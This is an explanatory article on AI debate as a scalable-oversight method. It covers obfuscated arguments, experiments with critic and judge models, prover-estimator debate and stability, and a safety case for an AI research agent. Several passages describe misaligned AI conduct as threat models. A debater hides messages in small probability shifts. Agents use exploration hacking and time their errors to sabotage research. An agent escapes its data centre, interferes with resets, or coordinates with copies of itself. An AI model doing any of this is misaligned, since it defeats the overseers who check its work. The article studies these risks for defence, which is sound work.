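Whether a question is open to obfuscation depends on how the debaters' knowledge fits the argument. In the 2020 account, the debaters have learned concepts that let them answer the question quickly, but someone can build a false argument whose flaw those concepts don't help them find. The honest side also has one of two problems. Either every argument a person could understand is so unwieldy that the debaters couldn't find an error in it, or there is an argument in which they could find an error, but they can't convince the judge that they could. A physicist, for example, might say that one way of setting up a problem feels clean and another feels messy. This judgment may be sound and based on hundreds of problems, but a layperson can't check it.

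Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes described two hopes for avoiding the problem. One is that it seldom comes up, because her recipe may not work for arbitrary claims. It needs a steady supply of relevant subclaims whose truth neither debater can judge. The other is that there is usually a compact honest argument that does not depend on every detail being right, and the honest debater can win by presenting it. She thinks it plausible that the honest players in her own experiments used poor tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

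Barnes says it is easy to give counterexamples to the idea that a compact argument is usually available, and takes one from Christiano. Suppose a model has read a lot of English and Klingon, but no translations between them. It becomes fluent in both, so it presumably knows a lot about what Klingon words mean. Two debaters disagree about whether a certain Klingon word means "great success" or "minor success". They could quote sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on what its other words mean. The model may also be unable to recall the sentences from which it learned the word, just as bilingual people don't remember where they learned most of their vocabulary. The honest debater therefore has the right answer but no short explanation for it and no reliable way to refute the wrong one. Barnes acknowledges that such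 cases may be relatively rare.

She also hopes for rules that can tell the two situations apart. The judge could trust a long argument if the debaters would easily have located any flaw in it, as with the primality test, and distrust it otherwise, as with the factors. Debate could then accept some arguments that are long and fragile but sound. It still wouldn't reach all of a model's knowledge, because some of that knowledge may have no supporting argument that people can understand.

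Barnes has always seen this as a problem of losing true conclusions, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. So she did not think the new rules should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who designed the rules, prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent, but only if the arguments meet a condition called stability. Li and colleagues have since improved the guarantees, but only for the same class of questions.

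Nobody knows how often obfuscation would occur in practice. The evidence comes from a small team whose members built the arguments themselves. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see datasets designed to provoke it.

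### Each debater must know what the other knows

Another commenter raised a simpler danger than obfuscation: one debater may know exactly where the flaw is while the other does not. Irving replied that the theory rules this out by assumption, and he summed up the requirement as "B knows what A knows". The theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, or learned shortcuts for solving problems, which in practice means using copies of one model or two very similar models. If the opponent can also see the first debater's reasoning, or at least the material it is working from, the first debater shouldn't be able to hide anything.

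If one debater is a much stronger model, the condition fails, and Irving expects the stronger one to find arguments that the weaker one can't defend against. This rules out having a trusted older model argue against an untrusted new one. Debaters of equal ability can also have unequal information. In the dispute over the supply contract, Bob could expose the lie because he had read the annex. If only Alice had the annex, Bob would have nothing to quote, even if he were just as capable.

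Two copies of a model also share its mistakes. If both believe the same false claim about contract law, neither will object when the other relies on it. Equal knowledge keeps one debater from exploiting the other's ignorance, but they still have to know enough to catch the errors that matter.

### Does the critic know more than the judge?

The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues most directly tests how much the debaters need to know. A model called the proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with the harder-to-beat form of consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

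There were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a grid.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and R is the share of solutions in that class that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose the proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge always agrees with it. The judge's accuracy is 60.8%, which sounds respectable. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

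| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
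| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings a lot and the other two not at all. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

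The pairings that benefited differed from the rest in how much better the critic was at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the solution alone. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the small Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the split, because on code the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, about nine points, yet only the Qwen pair benefited. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that doesn't explain it either.

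The judge also has to use what the critic offers. Elasky and colleagues reviewed verdicts to check whether judges had worked through the problem themselves. Judges in the successful pairings nearly always had. Those in the other two pairings did so much less often once a critic was present, and tended to summarise what the critic had said. Their critics also knew little that they didn't, so we can't tell from this study which of the two conditions matters more.

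Carro and colleagues chose their debater because it ranked above the judges on general leaderboards. Elasky's results suggest that these rankings are too coarse a measure.

#### Checking or agreeing?

A later result makes the judges look less careful. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues reported that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. The checking rates published in the earlier review don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

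If judges mostly adopt the critic's view, debate does little more than replace their opinion with that of a better-informed model. This is useful as long as the critic is honest, but such judges would do little to resist a critic that had learned to mislead them.

The same update added mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of the three new pairings. In one of those two, debate led only because consultancy lowered the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy. In the three pairings that benefited on code and logic, the judge scored 15 to 19 points higher after debate than with the solution alone.

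#### Rebuttals made no difference

After the critic's opening statement, the proposer and critic could answer each other. In the successful pairings, judges who saw these rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw only the opening statement, so one objection from one critic provided essentially all the benefit.

This doesn't fit well with the theory, which relies on each side answering the other. The format may be partly responsible. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut. A critic trained only to win might invent many more. One commenter said more broadly that the set-up was less an adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models under both kinds of rules.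 They had measured only how well judges label answers, so rebuttals might still help in training.

#### How firm are the numbers?

Some of the gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points on code instead of 14.0, because the judge did better after consultancy. The logic pairings were not rerun with that prompt. The commenter also objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who gives both verdicts equally often, which might overstate debate's advantage. In reply, Elasky and colleagues published plain accuracy figures, which show smaller but still statistically significant gains of 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude Opus. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least on code, where a second independent consultant brought no significant improvement.

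The rule about critic and judge rests on five pairings, and they acknowledge that it is a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law. They derived it from the same five results that it explains. They also note that the study doesn't directly address obfuscated arguments. A faulty program fails on some particular input, and a capable critic can often find one.

### When the debater would have picked the wrong side

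An earlier experiment gives some idea of what happens when a debater defends the right answer only because it was assigned. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. To estimate how hard each question was, they let an early version of the debater choose which of the two answers it would rather defend. It chose the right one 66% of the time.

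They compared debate with ordinary (single) consultancy and two variants of it. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's separate verdicts on two advisers, one arguing for each answer. In double consultancy, the judge reads both advisers' speeches together, but the advisers never see each other's arguments.

| Format | Judge accuracy when the debater preferred the right answer | Judge accuracy when it preferred the wrong answer |
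|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Judges were about 17 points less accurate after debates in which the model would have preferred the wrong answer. But they were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, whichever answer the model would have preferred.

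Most of that advantage came from hearing both sides. Double consultancy did almost as well as debate, even though neither adviser could respond to the other. Judges were as accurate with one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as with two-turn debates. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, and one then gets stuck repeating the same phrase dozens of times. With debaters like these, it is hard to know whether the judge ignored good rebuttals or never received any.

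Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, and the improvement was significant on both groups of questions. The trained debater also quoted about twice as many words from the story as it had before. Models trained as consultants quoted less, and training them did not make the judge more accurate.

The 17-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the debater's knowledge alone. The model had learned to defend answers, not to choose them, so its preference may partly reflect which side was easier to argue. A confusing story would also make the question harder for both the debater and the judge. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the questions and the judge the same and comparing a pair of debaters that can answer a question unaided with a pair that can't.

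## Why debate probabilities instead of yes-or-no claims?

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't tell which step is false, but can still say how likely each step is to be true. If exactly one of ten steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has a 90% chance of being true. Newer debate rules let debaters state these probabilities.

Debate can involve probabilities in three ways, and a result about one doesn't apply to the others. A judge can report a confidence instead of naming a winner. The claim under debate can itself be a probability, as with the ten steps. And a mathematical guarantee can hold for most of a system's answers without guaranteeing any particular one.

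### The judge's confidence

In the hidden-story experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges gave a probability for each answer after every round. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers they give a probability of 80% are right, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated judge can still be useless. For example, a judge who says 50% on every two-choice question is perfectly calibrated if both answers are equally likely to be right.

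Judges will report what they believe only if it pays to do so. Michael and colleagues ranked them by the score

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Suppose a judge believes an answer is 70% likely to be right. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, reporting 70% gives an expected score of

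0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) ≈ −0.88

Reporting 99% would give −2.00, because the rare mistakes are penalised so heavily, and reporting 50% would give −1. If the score were simply p, the judge would do best to exaggerate and report 100%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if only an honest report maximises the expected score.

Michael and colleagues sorted the judges' final probabilities into ten-point bands and compared each band with the share of correct answers in it. The average gap was 11 percentage points after human debates and 17 after human consultancies. Judges in debates tended to be too cautious below 90% and too confident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

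Consultancy looks worse by this score than by accuracy. Judges were right after 74% of consultancies with human consultants, but their average score was −1.24, compared with −0.89 after debates. They would have scored −1 by saying 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost, and most of the loss came from confident mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. They measured judges' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

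Michael and colleagues hoped that having judges report their confidence would make failures less harmful. If both sides' arguments become too complicated to follow, the judge can stay near 50% instead of confidently choosing the wrong side. This depends on judges being well calibrated when they feel sure, but the judges in their study were worst calibrated at high confidence.

### A claim about what people would say

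Careful people often disagree. For example, three out of four reviewers might say that a study has a clear methodological flaw. If two debaters argue over "this study is flawed", the verdict then depends on which reviewer happens to judge. They could instead debate whether "75% of reviewers would call this study flawed", and asking more reviewers could settle the question.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a set of rules on claims of this kind. They model a task as a list of instructions, M, that calls for human judgment at some steps. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Because people's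 judgments vary, the same instructions can lead to different answers on different occasions. Alice therefore claims that

P[M(x) = 1] ≥ 2/3

or, in words, that carrying out the instructions on question x gives "yes" at least two thirds of the time. The debate goes through the instructions in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out "yes", for example 75% that a person would find a flaw in a certain study.
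2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part. The step comes out "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability, so neither debater can fix the outcome alone.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability.
4. If he does, the judge puts that one step to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her number, and Bob wins if it isn't.
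5. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

When the claim is true, an honest Alice wins at least three fifths of the time. When the instructions would give "yes" less than a third of the time, an honest Bob keeps her to at most two fifths of the wins. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The guarantee doesn't cover questions for which the instructions would give "yes" between one third and two thirds of the time.

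The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than carrying out the instructions, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the instructions. This holds only if small errors don't build up. If every human probability shifts by one percentage point, the final probability must shift by at most K points, for some fixed K. The judge's work grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

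The number of answers the judge needs can be enormous even if it doesn't grow. In the published rules, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers, where d is 150K, and compares them with Alice's probability to within 1/(4d). Even if K is only 1, settling one step takes about 20 million answers. The proof's constants are larger than necessary, but even with tighter ones, measuring a share near 75% to within a sixth of a percentage point would take a few hundred thousand answers. The result shows how the judge's work grows, but nobody could follow the rules as written.

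Alice also has to write out the whole argument. In their 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to documenting a program so fully that the documentation answers every plausible criticism. This requirement lets an honest debater with limited computing power always find the faulty step.

### What small inaccuracies can carry

Because the judge measures people's opinions only approximately, Alice's probabilities can be slightly off without making her lose the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use this slack to send a message. To reveal a fact unrelated to the question, she raises each probability a little if the fact is true and lowers it if the fact is false. As long as each shift is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning changes by little more than a percentage point. But the information about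 the fact accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift.

One everyday example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice wins with true evidence that it is, and the evidence she chooses also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

Under the theorem, if K is 1, each shift has to stay below 1/2,400, and the hidden fact becomes clear only after roughly 2,400² rounds, or nearly six million. Holland and colleagues also count information as disclosed if it is in the transcript, whether or not a reader would notice it. The bridge example is more worrying than the theorem, because a debater can disclose information by choosing among true arguments, without giving any inaccurate probabilities. Holland and colleagues didn't test either kind of disclosure with AI debaters.

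A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of many rounds. This exposes errors in the same direction even if each is too small to challenge alone. With a window of W rounds, Alice wins at most one debate in 150 if she shifts every probability by at least 1/(d√W), and at least three fifths of debates if she reports honestly. To catch shifts as small as 1/(16d), the judge has to check at least 256 rounds. The remedy doesn't stop a debater from steering the judge by choosing which true evidence to present.

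### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep recursive debate, in which nobody has to write out the whole argument, without rewarding arguments whose flaws nobody can find. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong, whereas under the older rules Bob had to find Alice's error.

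These are the steps in the July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, which corrects the definition of stability behind the main theorem:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice charges that Bob's probability is too low or too high, or accepts it as about right.
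4. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Both sides have agreed in advance on a rule for working out the claim from them, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
5. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He says how likely each one is and also how likely they are to be true or false together.
6. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the agreed rule turns these into a "yes" (1) or "no" (0) on the claim. This is the consistency check. Alice receives

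   multiplier × charge × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

   where the charge is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".
7. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 6 begin again with Bob's probability for it.
8. At the last level, a person decides whether the subclaim holds, and that decision replaces the random draw. Alice has to supply the evidence for it without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it.

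Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The multiplier grows by a factor of ρ at each level, where ρ measures how much an error in the subclaims can grow by the time it reaches the conclusion.

In the outline that Brown-Cohen and Irving posted in June 2025, the judge compares Bob's old and new probabilities in every round, and the reward depends on the round but not on the size of Bob's error. In the 2026 version, the agreed rule compares the probabilities, so the debate needs a human only at the end, and Alice gets only a tiny reward when Bob's error is tiny.

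#### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose the question is whether a warehouse flooded before some goods left it, and it did. Alice offers three pieces of evidence: an alarm log, a dated photograph and a delivery note that mentions wet boxes. All three are sound, and under the agreed rule the claim stands if at least two of them are. With one level of subclaims and ρ set to 2, the multipliers are 1/4 for the opening reward, 1/2 for the consistency check and 1 for the human decision. Alice answers "yes" and says "too low" whenever Bob's probability is below 100%. Her average rewards are:

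| Bob's probabilities | Opening | Consistency check | Human decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the flood, 100% for each piece of evidence | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the flood, 100% for each piece of evidence | 0.05 | ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the flood, 47% for each piece of evidence | 0.05 | 0 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the flood and then tells the truth about the evidence, so the consistency check catches him. In the third, he keeps his story consistent, which forces him to say there is an 80% chance that at least two pieces of evidence are false. He stays closest to the truth by saying that, in that case, exactly two are false and any pair is equally likely. Each piece then has a 1 − 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 47% chance of being sound. The person at the end finds that the piece Alice picked is sound.

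Either way, Bob gains 0.20 at the start by lying but loses at least 0.40 later. The rewards have to grow because if all the multipliers were 1, Alice would get 1 from an honest Bob but only 0.2 + 0.53 = 0.73 from the consistent liar, so Bob would do better by lying.

#### When neither side can find the flaw

Now suppose Alice is lying. She claims that a program is correct and offers ten steps, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it 0%, and Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which makes every step 90% likely to be true. Every random draw includes one false step, so the rule always returns "no". That agrees with Bob's 0%, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check.

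Alice has to pick a step and say which way Bob is wrong. If she says "too low", her average reward is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

If she says "too high", the signs change but the sum is still zero, so she earns nothing. An honest Alice with a stable argument would have earned 0.25.

Bob's defence works only because he can say that exactly one step is false. If he could only give each of the ten steps a separate 90% probability of being true, the steps would be drawn independently. All ten would be true 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, and Alice would receive ½ × 0.35 ≈ 0.17 on average for a false claim.

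Here too, Bob must know whatever Alice knows. If only Alice knew which step was false, she could pick it, claim that 90% was too high and receive 0.9 for exposing the flaw in her own argument.

To prove that Bob can always defend himself this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a procedure that repeatedly corrects his probabilities. It starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. It then adjusts the probabilities whenever a test that Alice could apply would distinguish them from the truth, on average over many questions. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left, so Alice can hardly ever gain by predicting which way Bob is wrong.

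Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but training still has to find it. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the theory covers only arguments with a few subclaims at each level.

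For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking Bob's probabilities from repeated samples of a language model or from its token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Token probabilities may be a poor choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested AI judges on 490 pairs of answers. The average error across probability bands was 0.12 when the judge stated a probability outright and 0.27 when token probabilities were used. Even the stated probabilities could be far off. When they were between 60% and 80%, the judge gave the first answer an average of 69%, but that answer was better only 46% of the time. The test did not involve debate, and a model trained as an estimator might do better.

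#### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness means that an honest prover can win with a true claim. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. Then her average reward on that question is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels. In the warehouse example this is 1/2² = 0.25.

Soundness means that lying doesn't pay. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward over all questions to

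(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η can be as small as anyone likes if Bob does more computation. With the warehouse settings, an Alice who is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.15 plus η. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a false claim fails even if Alice presents it through a fragile argument. But a true claim also fails if Alice knows only fragile arguments for it.

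Under both theorems, Alice's reward is highest when she answers correctly. If her arguments meet the conditions on nearly all questions, then once training has settled she is right on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of them, where ε is small and depends on how often the conditions fail. If the average reward reaches the level that completeness predicts, a developer can also tell, without an answer key, that most of Alice's answers are right.

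That reading assumes a well-trained Bob, since a weak one would let Alice collect rewards for false claims. In the theory, Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob finds the best reply to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium), so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. The training signal for honesty also weakens quickly as debates get deeper. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, honesty is worth only 1/2,048 on average, while a single human decision can move the reward by up to 1.

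All of this assumes that people's answers are correct. In a comment on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner imagined people who consider any negatively worded claim improbable. Because Alice writes the subclaims, she could then steer Bob into contradicting either the human or himself. Irving replied that debate is a fast substitute for having people judge every branch of the argument, and that biased people would spoil the slow version too.

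### Yes-or-no claims with random checks

In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that the estimator's probabilities aren't essential. In their rules, Alice labels each subclaim true or false, and Bob picks one at random for the next round. Suppose the warehouse did not flood, but Alice labels all three pieces of evidence as sound. At least two labels must be wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one at least two thirds of the time. He doesn't have to judge any of the evidence, because the agreed rule and Alice's labels tell him how to weight his choice. If too few errors could overturn the conclusion, as in the ten-step argument about the program, he points this out and Alice loses at once.

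At each level Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The three-part warehouse argument has a ρ of 1.5. With ten levels of such arguments, Bob would catch a lie in a single debate about one time in 58, and in 200 debates he would catch it about 97% of the time.

In prover-estimator debate, lying doesn't benefit a debater on average over many questions. The rules of Li and colleagues discourage each false claim separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Debating probabilities is therefore one way to cope with a flaw that nobody can find, but for stable arguments, random checks of yes-or-no claims also cope with it and give a stronger guarantee.

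### A guarantee for most answers

Even perfect debate rules don't produce a perfect system, because training doesn't reach perfect play and judges make mistakes. In UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving consider what a developer could do with a system that is right only most of the time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

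In this setting, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It uses debates to evaluate the agent's actions and keeps retraining the agent on the results. A copy of the model, trained as a checker, debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

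The argument makes four claims. First, training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. Second, an agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Third, continued training keeps the error rate below some limit ε while the agent is in use. Fourth, an agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last part holds only where single errors do little damage. In 200 actions with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is

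1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the errors are badly designed experiments, someone can repeat the work and retrain the agent. But if a single wrong action could let the agent escape from the data centre, an error rate of 1% would be far too high, and retraining would come too late. UK AISI acknowledges that the argument fails in such settings. One idea for extending it is to debate possible actions before the agent takes any of them.

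The sketch also excludes questions that call for a value judgment and limits the agent to conceptual and empirical problems in AI research, such as how a piece of software should store its context. UK AISI expects people to have fewer systematic biases on these problems. But in his reply to Steiner, Irving pointed out that many organisations plan to use such methods for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Such a bias would affect the research that the sketch is about.

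Several of the assumptions are unproven. Nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which an agent avoids certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. UK AISI thinks this is the main obstacle to successful training, but calls that view "mostly a hunch". It offers no evidence that the relevant arguments are stable, and only weak evidence that ordinary training methods can find the best play in a reasonable time. It also says it is hard to know how much systematic human error would be acceptable. It concludes that developers can't yet make a strong case of this kind.

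### Ten errors in two hundred actions

The fourth part of the argument depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. UK AISI assumes the worst about each error, as though an adversary had chosen it. Suppose a run consists of 200 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions. The average run has two errors. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten or more is

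Σ (from k = 10 to 200) C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00004

or about one run in 25,000.

Now suppose the agent makes no errors in 95% of runs and is wrong 20% of the time in the other 5%, perhaps because those runs involve a subject that the judges all tend to get wrong. The overall error rate is still 1%. But the bad runs have about 40 errors each and almost always reach ten, so the chance of sabotage is about 5%, more than a thousand times higher than before.

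An agent that could choose when to make its errors would do even more damage. It could make exactly ten errors in every fifth run and none in the others. The average error rate would still be 1%, but 20% of runs would end in sabotage. This is the highest sabotage rate possible with a 1% average error rate, since ten errors in more than a fifth of runs would push the average above 1%.

The developer would therefore need a limit on errors within each run. If no run could contain more than two errors, a run with ten would be impossible. The repeated checks of the finished paper also rely on their errors being independent. If each check misses a false paper 10% of the time, five independent checks all miss it once in 100,000, but five checks that always make the same mistakes all miss it 10% of the time.

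Errors can also add up across runs. Five runs with two errors each would reach the ten that sabotage requires, so the company resets the data centre after every run. UK AISI notes that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent might also make matching choices without communicating, because every run uses the same underlying model.

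## Which arguments survive small errors in their evidence?

Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' random checks help an honest debater only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the evidence can cause only a small error about the conclusion. Researchers who combine many medical trials often test for something similar by leaving out one trial at a time and seeing whether the overall result changes.

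How much harm an error does depends on how the evidence supports the conclusion. In the debate about the faulty program, all ten steps had to be right. Bob could say that exactly one step was wrong and that each was equally likely to be the wrong one. This gave the program no chance of being correct, yet lowered the probability of each step by only 10 percentage points. Suppose instead that a conclusion rests on eleven separate pieces of evidence and stands if at least six are sound. To overturn it, Bob has to say that at least six pieces are false at once. If he can lower the probability of each piece by only 10 points, he can lower the probability of the conclusion by at most 11/6 × 10 ≈ 18 points.

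### The definition and its correction

Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let f be the agreed rule that turns answers into a "yes" or "no" on the main claim. Bob's probabilities describe how likely he thinks each combination of answers z is. The argument is ρ-stable if, whatever probabilities Bob chooses,

P[f(z) ≠ f(z*)] ≤ ρ × maxᵢ P[zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*]

The left side is Bob's error about the conclusion, and the right side is ρ times his largest error about any subclaim.

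Take the flooded warehouse again, with its alarm log, photograph and delivery note. All three are sound, and the claim needs two of them. Suppose Bob gives each piece a 10% chance of being false. His error about the flood then depends on how he thinks those chances are connected:

| Bob's view of the errors | Chance he gives to fewer than two pieces being sound |
|---|---|
| Each piece fails independently | 2.8% |
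| All three fail together or not at all | 10% |
| Exactly two fail together or none do, each pair 5% of the time | 15% |

The last row is the worst case, so ρ is 15/10 = 1.5.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" (2025) measures Bob's errors by conditional probabilities, the ones he gives to a subclaim once the answers to earlier subclaims are fixed. An argument counts as stable if its conclusion holds up whenever all of these are nearly right. That test excludes the last row of the table, because one of Bob's conditional probabilities there is off by 100 points: if the log is false and the photograph is sound, he is certain that the delivery note is false, although it is in fact sound. The worst remaining case is the first row, so the two-out-of-three rule appears to shrink errors to less than a third of their size.

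But Bob can give the probabilities in the last row during a debate. The combination that exposes his absurd certainty occurs only 5% of the time, so Alice can seldom earn a reward from it. In July 2026 the designers therefore switched to marginal probabilities, which give the chance that each subclaim is true without assuming anything about the others. The error in these probabilities is 10 points in all three rows, and the definition has to allow for the worst row.

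With this change, ρ can't be less than 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its evidence, because Bob can always claim that a damaging set of errors occurs together. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where someone who assigns each subclaim a 90% probability should assign the main claim about 95%. No argument meets that standard under the corrected definition, so an honest debater can at most hope that errors don't grow much.

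### Sixty-six papers or fifty

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent, Alice, who has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept her claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

If Alice's claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it doesn't support the assumption is at least 17/66, or slightly more than one in four. Ten such picks would catch Alice about 95% of the time.

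If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, she loses her majority if even one of those 50 doesn't. Bob has a one in 50 chance of finding that paper if he checks one at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He would instead object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice would lose. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction when each piece of evidence depends on fuzzy human judgment.

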